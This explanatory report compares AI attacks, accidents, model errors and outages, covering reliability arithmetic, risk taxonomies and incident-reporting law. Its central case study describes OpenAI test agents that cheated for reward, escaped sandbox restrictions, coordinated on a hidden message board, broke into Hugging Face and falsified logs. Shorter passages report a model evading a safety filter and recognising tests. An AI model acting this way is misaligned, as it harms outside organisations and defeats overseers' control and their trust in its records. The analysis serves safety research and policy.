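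A safeguard can itself make a system less secure. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends requests related to hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the coding requests that received a valid answer, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack again went through Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests.

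The comparison is not entirely fair, because the filter does not choose requests at random, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. A filter against one kind of misuse had exposed users to another. But switching to an older model made no real difference on the mixed tasks, where the success rates were 0.06% and 0.07%, so someone who tested only those tasks would have missed the problem. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

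Changes to an API can also affect test results. Gray Swan found that the model had reasoned in some runs labelled "without thinking", where it was supposed to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Anthropic had changed a default setting in its API, and Gray Swan's software relied on the old one. The success rate for Opus 5 working through a screen without reasoning was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in the September card. Part of the increase may come from the switch to older models, which the September tests were the first to include.

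A company that wants to estimate how likely accidents are therefore needs to know what has changed since the last accident, which data each agent and employee can reach, and whether anyone has recently restored a backup. Near misses are also useful. If a confirmation screen stops ten mistaken deletions a month, the company learns more from those than from knowing that no mistaken deletion got through all year.

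### Two services at 99.5%

Outages are the easiest of these risks to measure, because services fail often enough to produce statistics. The availability formula given earlier yields 99.5% both for a service that runs 199 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair, and for one that runs 1,990 hours and takes ten. The first service has about 44 short interruptions a year, and the second has about four long ones.

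A hospital ward can cope with a one-hour failure much more easily than with a ten-hour one. The longer failures are also harder to predict. If failures come at random, an average of 44 short ones a year means 44 give or take 7, while an average of four long ones means four give or take 2. An operator therefore learns very little from seeing the number of long failures rise from four to six.

A customer can buy a second service as a backup. If each service is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down for

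0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 13 minutes a year.

If instead a tenth of each service's downtime has a shared cause, such as a data centre failure, both are down together for that 0.05% of the year, or about 4 hours 23 minutes. The rest of their downtime still overlaps by chance for about 11 minutes. The total is roughly 4.5 hours, about 20 times as long as before. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, in which beta is the shared fraction of failures, here 0.1.

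A customer can also use the model to decide what to pay for. A third independent service would cut the 13 minutes to about four seconds, but if the shared cause brings down all three services, the customer still loses more than four hours. If the original two services were each available 99.9% of the time instead of 99.5%, with a tenth of their downtime still shared, the customer would lose about 53 minutes. Keeping them at 99.5% but cutting the shared downtime to a hundredth of the total would reduce the loss to about 39 minutes. A customer may therefore do better to buy two less reliable services from separate suppliers than two more reliable ones housed in the same building.

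Beta is much harder to measure than availability. If a shared failure happens once a year on average, 37% of years will have none, so a year without one is weak evidence that the services are separate. The customer has to ask both providers what they share, and may not get an answer.

This arithmetic doesn't hold if an attacker causes the outage. Someone who can flood one service with requests may be able to flood both at once, or may wait until the first fails and then attack the backup. Both services can then stay down for as long as the attack continues.

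### The four kinds compared

The table lists outages separately because they have their own statistics, even though any of the other three can cause one.

| | Usual cause | How to estimate the rate | Does it react to defences? | What a passed test proves | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Limits of the model or its training | Random samples of real requests | Rarely | The rate is probably below 3/n for similar requests | The developer, by retraining; customers can check answers |
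| Attack | An adversary | The attacker's likely costs and gains, plus tests by people who adapt | Yes | These attackers failed with this much time and money | Developer and operator, often only together |
| Accident | Mistakes in building, configuring or running the system | Number and type of changes, near misses | Not on purpose, but a new safeguard can cause a new accident | This version survived the faults that somebody thought of | Whoever controls the releases and permissions |
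| Outage | Failed parts, overload or any of the above | Time between failures, time to repair, shared causes | Only if an attacker causes it | The backup took over at that load on that day | The provider and its suppliers; customers can arrange a substitute |

A customer who rents a model can make few of the repairs in the last column, but decides which tools the model may use. Restricting those tools limits the damage from attacks, accidents and model errors.

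### Where the contrast weakens

Ordinary users can find rare failures without looking for them if there are enough users. As Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out, developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send a popular model billions a day. The same query may also produce a harmful answer on one occasion and a harmless one on the next. If users send n queries that produce a harmful answer with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

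1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

When all the probabilities are equal, this formula is the same as the one for repeated attacks, so a million innocent users can have the same effect as one persistent attacker. Suppose that one query in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer half the time and the others never do. A test with 1,000 queries has about a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem, but a million real queries have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

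Jones and colleagues offer a way to forecast such failures. They measured how likely each query in a small test was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. From 900 queries they could forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, and in tests of misuse 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt, so it cannot replace tests like the one Nasr and colleagues ran.

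Model errors are also less scattered when many people ask the same thing. After a drug recall, thousands of doctors might ask about the same drug on the same morning, and a model that gets the answer wrong would get it wrong for all of them. And a user who happens to find an input that causes an error can post it online, where an attacker can find and use it.

Some attacks, however, are so crude and widespread that agents encounter them at random, at a fairly predictable rate. If about eight web pages in a million contain planted instructions, as the search of 1.2 billion addresses suggested, an agent that reads ten million random pages will encounter about 80. Its operator can count them in the logs and estimate how many to expect next month. That estimate becomes unreliable if someone plants instructions aimed at that operator's agent.

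A model can sometimes react to defences too. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around a safety filter in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the answers it monitored, usually to finish a user's task. Its examination of the model's internal signals also suggested that the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it, though there was little sign that it deliberately did worse in tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the rule of three underestimates its error rate, even with no attacker involved. Testers would then have to search for failures as an attacker does, or measure the model on real work that shows no sign of being a test.

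## Can attacks, accidents and model failures be kept apart?

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports at least 74 classifications of AI risk. Several of the best known put attacks and a model's own failures under separate headings. They agree less about where to put accidents and outages, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits several headings.

### How four classifications draw the line

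The MIT AI Risk Repository collects more than 1,700 risks from existing lists and sorts each by subject and by cause. Attacks on AI systems go under the subject "privacy and security", while unreliable models and models with the wrong goals go under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The sorting by cause records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release.

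The coding by cause can describe an accident even when no subject heading covers it. It treats a thief who uses a stolen key and an engineer who enters a bad setting as human causes after release that differ only in intent. Outages have no obvious place in the sorting by subject. The nearest heading is for models that lack capability or robustness, which fits poorly when the model works but the login page is broken.

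NIST separates risks inherent in a model from risks created by an adversary, mostly by listing them under different names. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as two qualities of a trustworthy system. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists confabulation, in which a model confidently makes something up, separately from information security. Resilience includes recovery from any unexpected event, so the framework groups attacks with outages that no attacker caused.

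*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. The paper gives the example of Alice sending Bob a message. Noise on the line might change a digit, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message was damaged. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key they share.

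The definition is less helpful with outages. Lin and colleagues define security as preserving availability against adversaries, so a power cut is not a security problem, and is a safety problem only if it harms someone. They acknowledge that others use these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts malicious use of AI as a safety problem.

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, splits a risk into two in its taxonomy if assessing it would take two different methods. It puts attacks under Security and Misuse, and unintended failures under Reliability, because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". Threat modelling involves working out who might attack, what they want and how they could get it, while quality assurance involves checking whether a product meets its specification. Eticas puts outages under Operational Resilience,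 a part of Reliability that it still labels "emerging" and has not yet developed into tests.

| Classification | Attack | Model's own failure | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Privacy and security | AI system safety, failures and limitations | No heading, nearest is lack of robustness |
| NIST framework | Secure and resilient | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient |
| Lin and colleagues | Security | Safety | Security if an attacker causes it, safety if it does unintended harm |
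| Eticas | Security and Misuse | Reliability | Operational Resilience, still provisional |

The table has no column for operating accidents because none of the four gives them a separate heading. Lin and colleagues include them in safety. Eticas divides them among categories, putting missing procedures under Governance and an agent that deletes too much under Agentic AI. DeepSeek's open database is hard to place in any of the four, because it was exposed by accident, but a system that lets any visitor read its records is insecure even if nobody steals them.

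The main worked example in the Eticas paper, a model revealing an email address from its prompt to someone who should not have it, also involves both attack and failure. An early version of GPT-4 did this 0% of the time when simply asked, 51% of the time after the prompt included one example of a model giving away such an address, and 84% after three examples. Eticas files all three results under Privacy and grades the model on the worst. An auditor who filed the 0% under Reliability and the 84% under Security might not notice that three examples were enough to raise the rate that far.

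### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes tell developers to install a package that does not exist. This is an ordinary model error, and usually the installation fails with an error message. But anyone can register an unused name in a public package registry. If an attacker registers the invented name and uploads malware under it, the next developer who follows the same advice installs the malware.

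*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this could happen. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 pieces of code, and about 20% of the packages the code called for did not exist. The rate was at least 5% for commercial models and about 22% for open ones. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may invent fewer names, especially if they can check that a package exists before they answer.

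An attacker cares less about how often a model invents names than about whether it repeats the same one. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the name appeared in all ten reruns.

Suppose that 50,000 developers ask a model the same question, that 2% of the answers contain one particular invented name, and that a tenth of the developers who see it install the package without checking. An attacker who registers the name gets into

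50,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 100 machines.

If the model instead picked a new name each time from a million plausible ones, the error rate would be just as high, but an attacker who registered a single name could expect almost no victims. A developer who tested only for accuracy would give both versions the same score.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested this in 2024 by registering an empty, harmless package as `huggingface-cli`, a made-up name that models had been generating. It had more than 30,000 downloads within three months. As with LiteLLM, the download count is not a count of victims, but the experiment shows that people and automated systems do install such packages.

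In the MIT repository's terms, this case needs two entries, an unintentional one for the AI that invented the name and an intentional one for the human who registered it. The model's developer can train it to invent fewer names, and the library can block names that models are known to invent. The defences against tampered packages described earlier offer less protection here. Pinning a version does not help if the package was malicious from the start, nor does a three-day cooldown if the attacker registered the name a month ago.

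Still, when an attacker exploits a model's mistake, the two causes remain distinct, and an investigator can say what each contributed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the public library of models, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the entire intrusion. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

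OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains that the agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, known as a flag. Because the test measures how well a model can hack, OpenAI ran it without all the safeguards of its public products. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got past both restrictions.

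The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

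The agents' motive was to pass the test. Many already had their flags, which they had worked out by cheating. They inferred from ExploitGym's published paper that the scoring program would also check how they had got the flags, and they hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised anyone's score. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Most of those active on the board at its height joined in anyway, though a few refused.

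Between 10 and 12 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network before a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. Staff opened a security incident, closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. They then resumed the tests, because those leading the response did not know how significant the message board was. By 8 July the agents had built a new message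 board. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### Attack, accident or model failure?

From Hugging Face's perspective, the incident was an attack. Until OpenAI came forward, it could not know whose agents were involved or why they had acted. The stolen credentials were unsafe to keep using even if there was a good explanation for the agents' actions.

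The attack on Hugging Face was an accident on OpenAI's part. Nobody at the company told the agents to carry it out, but the company had run a model with strong hacking skills behind barriers that failed. Willison therefore calls the event "an accidental cyber-attack".

The incident also began with a failure of the model. OpenAI identifies four tendencies that contributed: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. It found that one training run had reinforced complex cheating of this kind. OpenAI is working on both the barriers and the model's training, because fixing one would not fix the other.

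These descriptions are compatible because they apply to different systems. Avižienis and colleagues observed that in ordinary software, one system's failure is an external fault for the next. OpenAI's model failed, its test environment did not contain the failure, and for Hugging Face the result was an attack. An incident database that allows only one label per event would have to omit two of these three descriptions, as well as the outage of 4 July.

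Intent is harder to deal with, because an agent can mean to break in without meaning any harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI said that its models had not acted maliciously. But the agents' messages show them planning to gain access.

The MIT repository can classify this case because it allows for an AI as the cause of an outcome, and calls the outcome intentional if the AI expected it while pursuing a goal. The case is harder to classify under Lin and colleagues' definitions, because the adversaries they list (hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders) are all people. Their definitions make the agents' misaligned goals a safety matter, although everything Hugging Face had to do to keep the agents out was security. The guide by NIST, NSA and CISA uses the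 term "control incident", which fits OpenAI's side of the event well but does not describe what happened to Hugging Face.

A defender can check whether an intruder changes its approach when something blocks it without settling whether a language model can intend anything. These agents did adapt, since they rebuilt their message board as soon as the service was running again. The earlier argument for testing attacks and model errors differently was that attackers adapt. It did not depend on malice, so a model that adapts in the same way needs the same kind of test.

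It also calls for the same kind of investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. They were trying to deceive the scoring program, apparently not human investigators. Even so, anyone investigating these cases would have to check the logs before relying on them, whereas an engineer looking into an ordinary model error can usually trust the log.

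Four incidents involving Claude, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, were closer to plain accidents. Anthropic says the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A more careful model might have realised that its targets were real. But correcting the configuration would have prevented these incidents, whereas OpenAI's agents had to overcome restrictions.

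In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times. It found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has found no resulting harm, and that the developer refused the malicious code Mythos 5 offered.

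### California's lawsuit

Calling the Hugging Face break-in an accident does not settle who is responsible for it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it misled the public.

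The state's case is based on what the company did, so the court may never have to decide what the agents intended. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta calls the attack foreseeable, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and calls its practices a public nuisance. Bonta also says that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

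California's best-known allegation is that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Smalley describes the same figure as the number of times OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents during testing. An agent can leave its test environment without attacking anyone, so not every escape was necessarily a break-in. The escapes may not all be separate events either, since the Hugging Face incident could count as one escape or as hundreds, depending on whether one counts the swarm of agents or each agent in it.

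The counting method could also affect the penalty. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 episodes counted as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be enormous if a court instead counted each person the company had misled.

### The case against separation

William Young and Nancy Leveson argue in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014) that analysts should not begin by asking about intent. Safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent losses caused by well-meaning people and security specialists those caused by malicious people, but the organisation wants to avoid the same losses either way. Young and Leveson therefore propose a joint method, STPA-Sec. Leveson had already attributed accidents to missing or unenforced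 constraints, and the method applies the same view to deliberate attacks.

The analysts first list the losses the organisation cannot accept and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what information each controller relies on. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late. They look for causes only after these steps, and they treat an attacker as one possible cause among several.

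Young and Leveson apply this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The constraint was that a centrifuge must never spin above its maximum speed. A controller might violate that constraint because a sensor has failed or because an attacker has sent a false reading. The plant needs to enforce the constraint in both cases, and its engineers can work that out without first guessing who might attack.

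For the hospital's dosing assistant, the unacceptable loss is a child harmed by an overdose, and the dangerous command is a displayed dose of 440 milligrams when 200 is correct. An obvious constraint is that ordinary software must reject any dose above a certain limit per kilogram. That catches the model's own arithmetic mistake. But in two of the four versions, the assistant had the child's weight as 44 kilograms instead of 20, and 440 milligrams is the right dose for 44 kilograms. If the check uses the assistant's figure for the weight, it will approve the overdose.

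STPA-Sec shows this because analysts using it identify what information each controller depends on. The check has to read the weight directly from the patient's record, refuse every dose when the record is unavailable, and take its limit from a source other than the guideline page. It would then stop all four overdoses, including the one an intruder caused, without anyone having to predict which one would happen. Separate safety and security teams might have designed four different checks.

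The Hugging Face incident gives the argument practical support. When the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's staff treated it as a security incident. They took the reasonable steps of repairing the service and closing a security hole, but they did not find out why a model was behaving like an intruder, and the tests resumed. An analysis that began with the loss, an attack on an outside company, would have had to consider the model and the barriers together. OpenAI attributes the delay to poor escalation of the early signs and does not say that a divide between safety and security staff caused it, so this single case is only suggestive.

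### Joint analysis, separate evidence

Nearly all of this is compatible with keeping the categories separate. An organisation can analyse its possible losses together, then collect different evidence about each cause and respond to each differently. Lin and colleagues, who insist on the distinction, also recommend considering safety and security together throughout a system's life.

Evidence that the hospital's new check catches accidents doesn't show that it would stop an attack. Testing it on random prescriptions would show how well it handles arithmetic mistakes and faulty releases, but not who can edit the dose limit. The intruder used a stolen password to change the guideline. If that password also allows changes to the limit, the intruder can alter both.

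Like Leveson's original method, STPA-Sec does not estimate how likely each cause is. A hospital that identifies forty missing constraints and has money to add only ten must still estimate the risks of accidents and attacks separately.

The responses in July were just as different. Hugging Face had to shut out the intruder, find out which data it had reached and prepare to contact anyone affected. OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed some of its training and began to teach its models to stop when a task is impossible.

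The method also works better for attacks that make a system do the wrong thing than for theft, because its diagrams show commands and information. A thief who copies a model's weights may leave every command correct and every reading accurate. Analysts can list "someone else has the weights" as a loss, but a conventional security review of who can read the file will probably help more.

So the reply holds for evidence and repair, but it is weaker for the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows the cause and who gets told can depend on how the incident is labelled. OpenAI's new procedure reflects this. Its monitors now alert researchers and security engineers together, and in the most severe cases responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

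Separate teams can also make choices that help one purpose and harm the other. Detailed logs help engineers trace a fault, but they also give an intruder more to steal. At Cursor, an intruder found credentials in the logs of the company's coding agents. Someone has to weigh the benefit of detailed logs against the risk, and neither team can do that alone.

The reply is weakest when the model itself behaves like an adversary, because the evidence is then hard to sort into attacks, accidents and model failures. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. But the agents in the incident shared what they found, and most of the 700 attackers joined an attack that a few others had made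 possible, so we could expect a hundredfold reduction to leave about 7 attackers only if the agents had acted independently. Seven agents might have got nowhere, or one of them might have found the way in. To find out, OpenAI would have to let a few persistent agents try, much as it would test a defence against human hackers.

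## How do laws, standards and insurers treat these risks?

The hospital whose assistant displayed a wrong dose would have to decide whom to tell. Some reporting rules depend on what caused the event, so the hospital would need to know whether an intruder was involved. Others depend only on how much harm followed or how long a service was down. An organisation that runs an AI system may have to follow several of these rules at once, and they do not always classify the same event the same way.

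### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, education, credit and some medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the article's provisions for each requirement.

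Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to alter the system's "use, outputs or performance". The article's examples of such attacks include poisoned training data, manipulated components and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

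The hospital's four wrong doses fit this scheme fairly well. The model's bad arithmetic falls under accuracy, the altered guideline under cybersecurity, and the faulty release and failed database under robustness. The provider must address all four, so it cannot avoid responsibility by disputing the cause. But the list of attacks ends with "model flaws", which blurs the line between a weakness and an attempt to exploit it.

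No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product law, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

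### Article 55 and the largest models

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article does not define "adequate" with anything like RAND's five security levels. It also contains no duty to keep a service running, so the developer of a chatbot that often goes down can still comply.

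Most large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in some details. Signatories agree to name the attackers they intend to keep out. The code also covers theft by insiders and by the model itself, which might copy its own weights to another machine. The events of July 2026 suggest that the code is right to treat a misbehaving model as a security problem.

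### Is an outage alone reportable?

An outage alone does not have to be reported under the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

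Almost every outage ends, so the disruption is hard to call irreversible. But an outage still counts as a serious incident if, for example, a patient dies because a hospital's system was down. The definition applies regardless of cause, so all four of the hospital's wrong doses would meet it if a child had been seriously harmed, and none would if a pharmacist had caught the mistake.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report an incident, counted from when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first, so it can report before anyone has explained the model's behaviour.

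The provider must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Engineers should therefore save a copy and notify the authorities before they retrain a model or delete a poisoned page to see whether the fault disappears.

If an AI system is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, to avoid duplicate reporting. Injuries are reported under medical device law, which has similar deadlines. If the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device, an overdose would be reported under that law.

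artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says these duties take effect on 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation does not change that date. But the regulation postponed the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. Read literally, the Act has required companies since August to report incidents involving a category of systems that will not exist in law until December 2027.

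Official guidance has not cleared this up. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but a draft appeared eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and no final version seems to have followed by early December 2026. The draft also leaves out incidents involving the largest general-purpose models.

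Article 55 requires reports on those models "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Signatories to the code of practice should make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. The code's deadlines for other harms match those in Article 73.

### The Commission's planned investigations

The first major case under Article 55 may concern the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's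 yearly sales.

The requests went out in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient. Among other things, the Office asked whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

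Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before release. Lawyers argue that the tests were therefore exempt. OpenAI's case looks fairly strong, because most of the trouble came from a model it had never meant to release.

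The Commission also has arguments on its side. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, a requirement that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

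Another, weaker argument is that the exemption does not apply because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" and the agents reached the real world. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product, with rules on consent and prior approval, and nobody planned for an agent to attack Hugging Face.

The timing may cause another dispute, because the break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although the duties in Article 55 had applied for almost a year. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the victim of such an attack could have reporting duties while the company whose agents carried it out had none under the AI Act.

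### Incidents in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law has four definitions of such an incident:

| Definition in SB 53 | Nearest term in this field | What must also happen |
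|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Attack | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Any cause | Harm from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Model failure or accident | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Model failure | Clear evidence of greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception |

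SB 53 distinguishes attacks from loss of control but puts both in the same reporting system, with the same deadline. Its threshold for reporting is high. If a spy stole the weights of a leading model without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it under the law's first definition of an incident, even though this is the theft that worries security specialists most. Large developers must still publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

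The Hugging Face incident would qualify most easily under the last definition, since no one was injured. But California would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and that getting around the company's restrictions revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Either could be hard to prove, which may partly explain why the state's lawsuit relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

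SB 53 does not cover outages, and it covers ordinary accidents, such as an open database, only if they lead to one of the four results.

### Voluntary standards

In the United States, federal guidance on securing AI systems is still unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft published for NIST in December 2025. It applies NIST's general, voluntary cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The framework includes recovery, so a company can use it to plan for an outage. The profile does not try to measure how often a model is wrong, which NIST covers in a separate framework.

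Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants asked for a consistent AI taxonomy, among other things. In November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments", and it had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most places.

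NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security measures to AI systems. The profile helps managers set priorities, while engineers should be able to use the overlays to see which measures to apply. NIST was still working on the overlays at the January workshop and does not appear to have published a complete final set.

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, with 13 principles that range from design to the disposal of old models and data. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. A company can require the standard in a contract and have an auditor check compliance.

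The British code is about security, but some of its measures also help detect accidents and model errors. Under the code, developers should test a major update as if it were a new model, which is good protection against a faulty release. Operators should also search their logs for unexpected behaviour, whether it comes from poisoned data or from changes in the world since the model was trained.

*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the EU training course *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, defines cybersecurity as protection from deliberate interference. But it defines a security incident more broadly, as any event that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. DeepSeek's open database would be an incident under the second definition even if no one had interfered with it.

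### Laws that measure the disruption

Banks have had to report serious computer failures for years, whatever the cause. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies. An incident counts as "major" if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or passes two of several thresholds. These thresholds include more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports an important function, and an effect on more than 10% of the clients who use the affected service.

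DORA therefore lets a bank report an intrusion as a major incident before it knows how many clients are affected, but the bank must measure the effects of an ordinary outage first. It must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

A second EU law, NIS2, covers essential services and much of the technology industry through national legislation. Its detailed rules require cloud providers to report when a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or when availability is limited for more than an hour for 5% of its EU users or a million of them, whichever is fewer. Disruption from scheduled maintenance is exempt only if it was planned.

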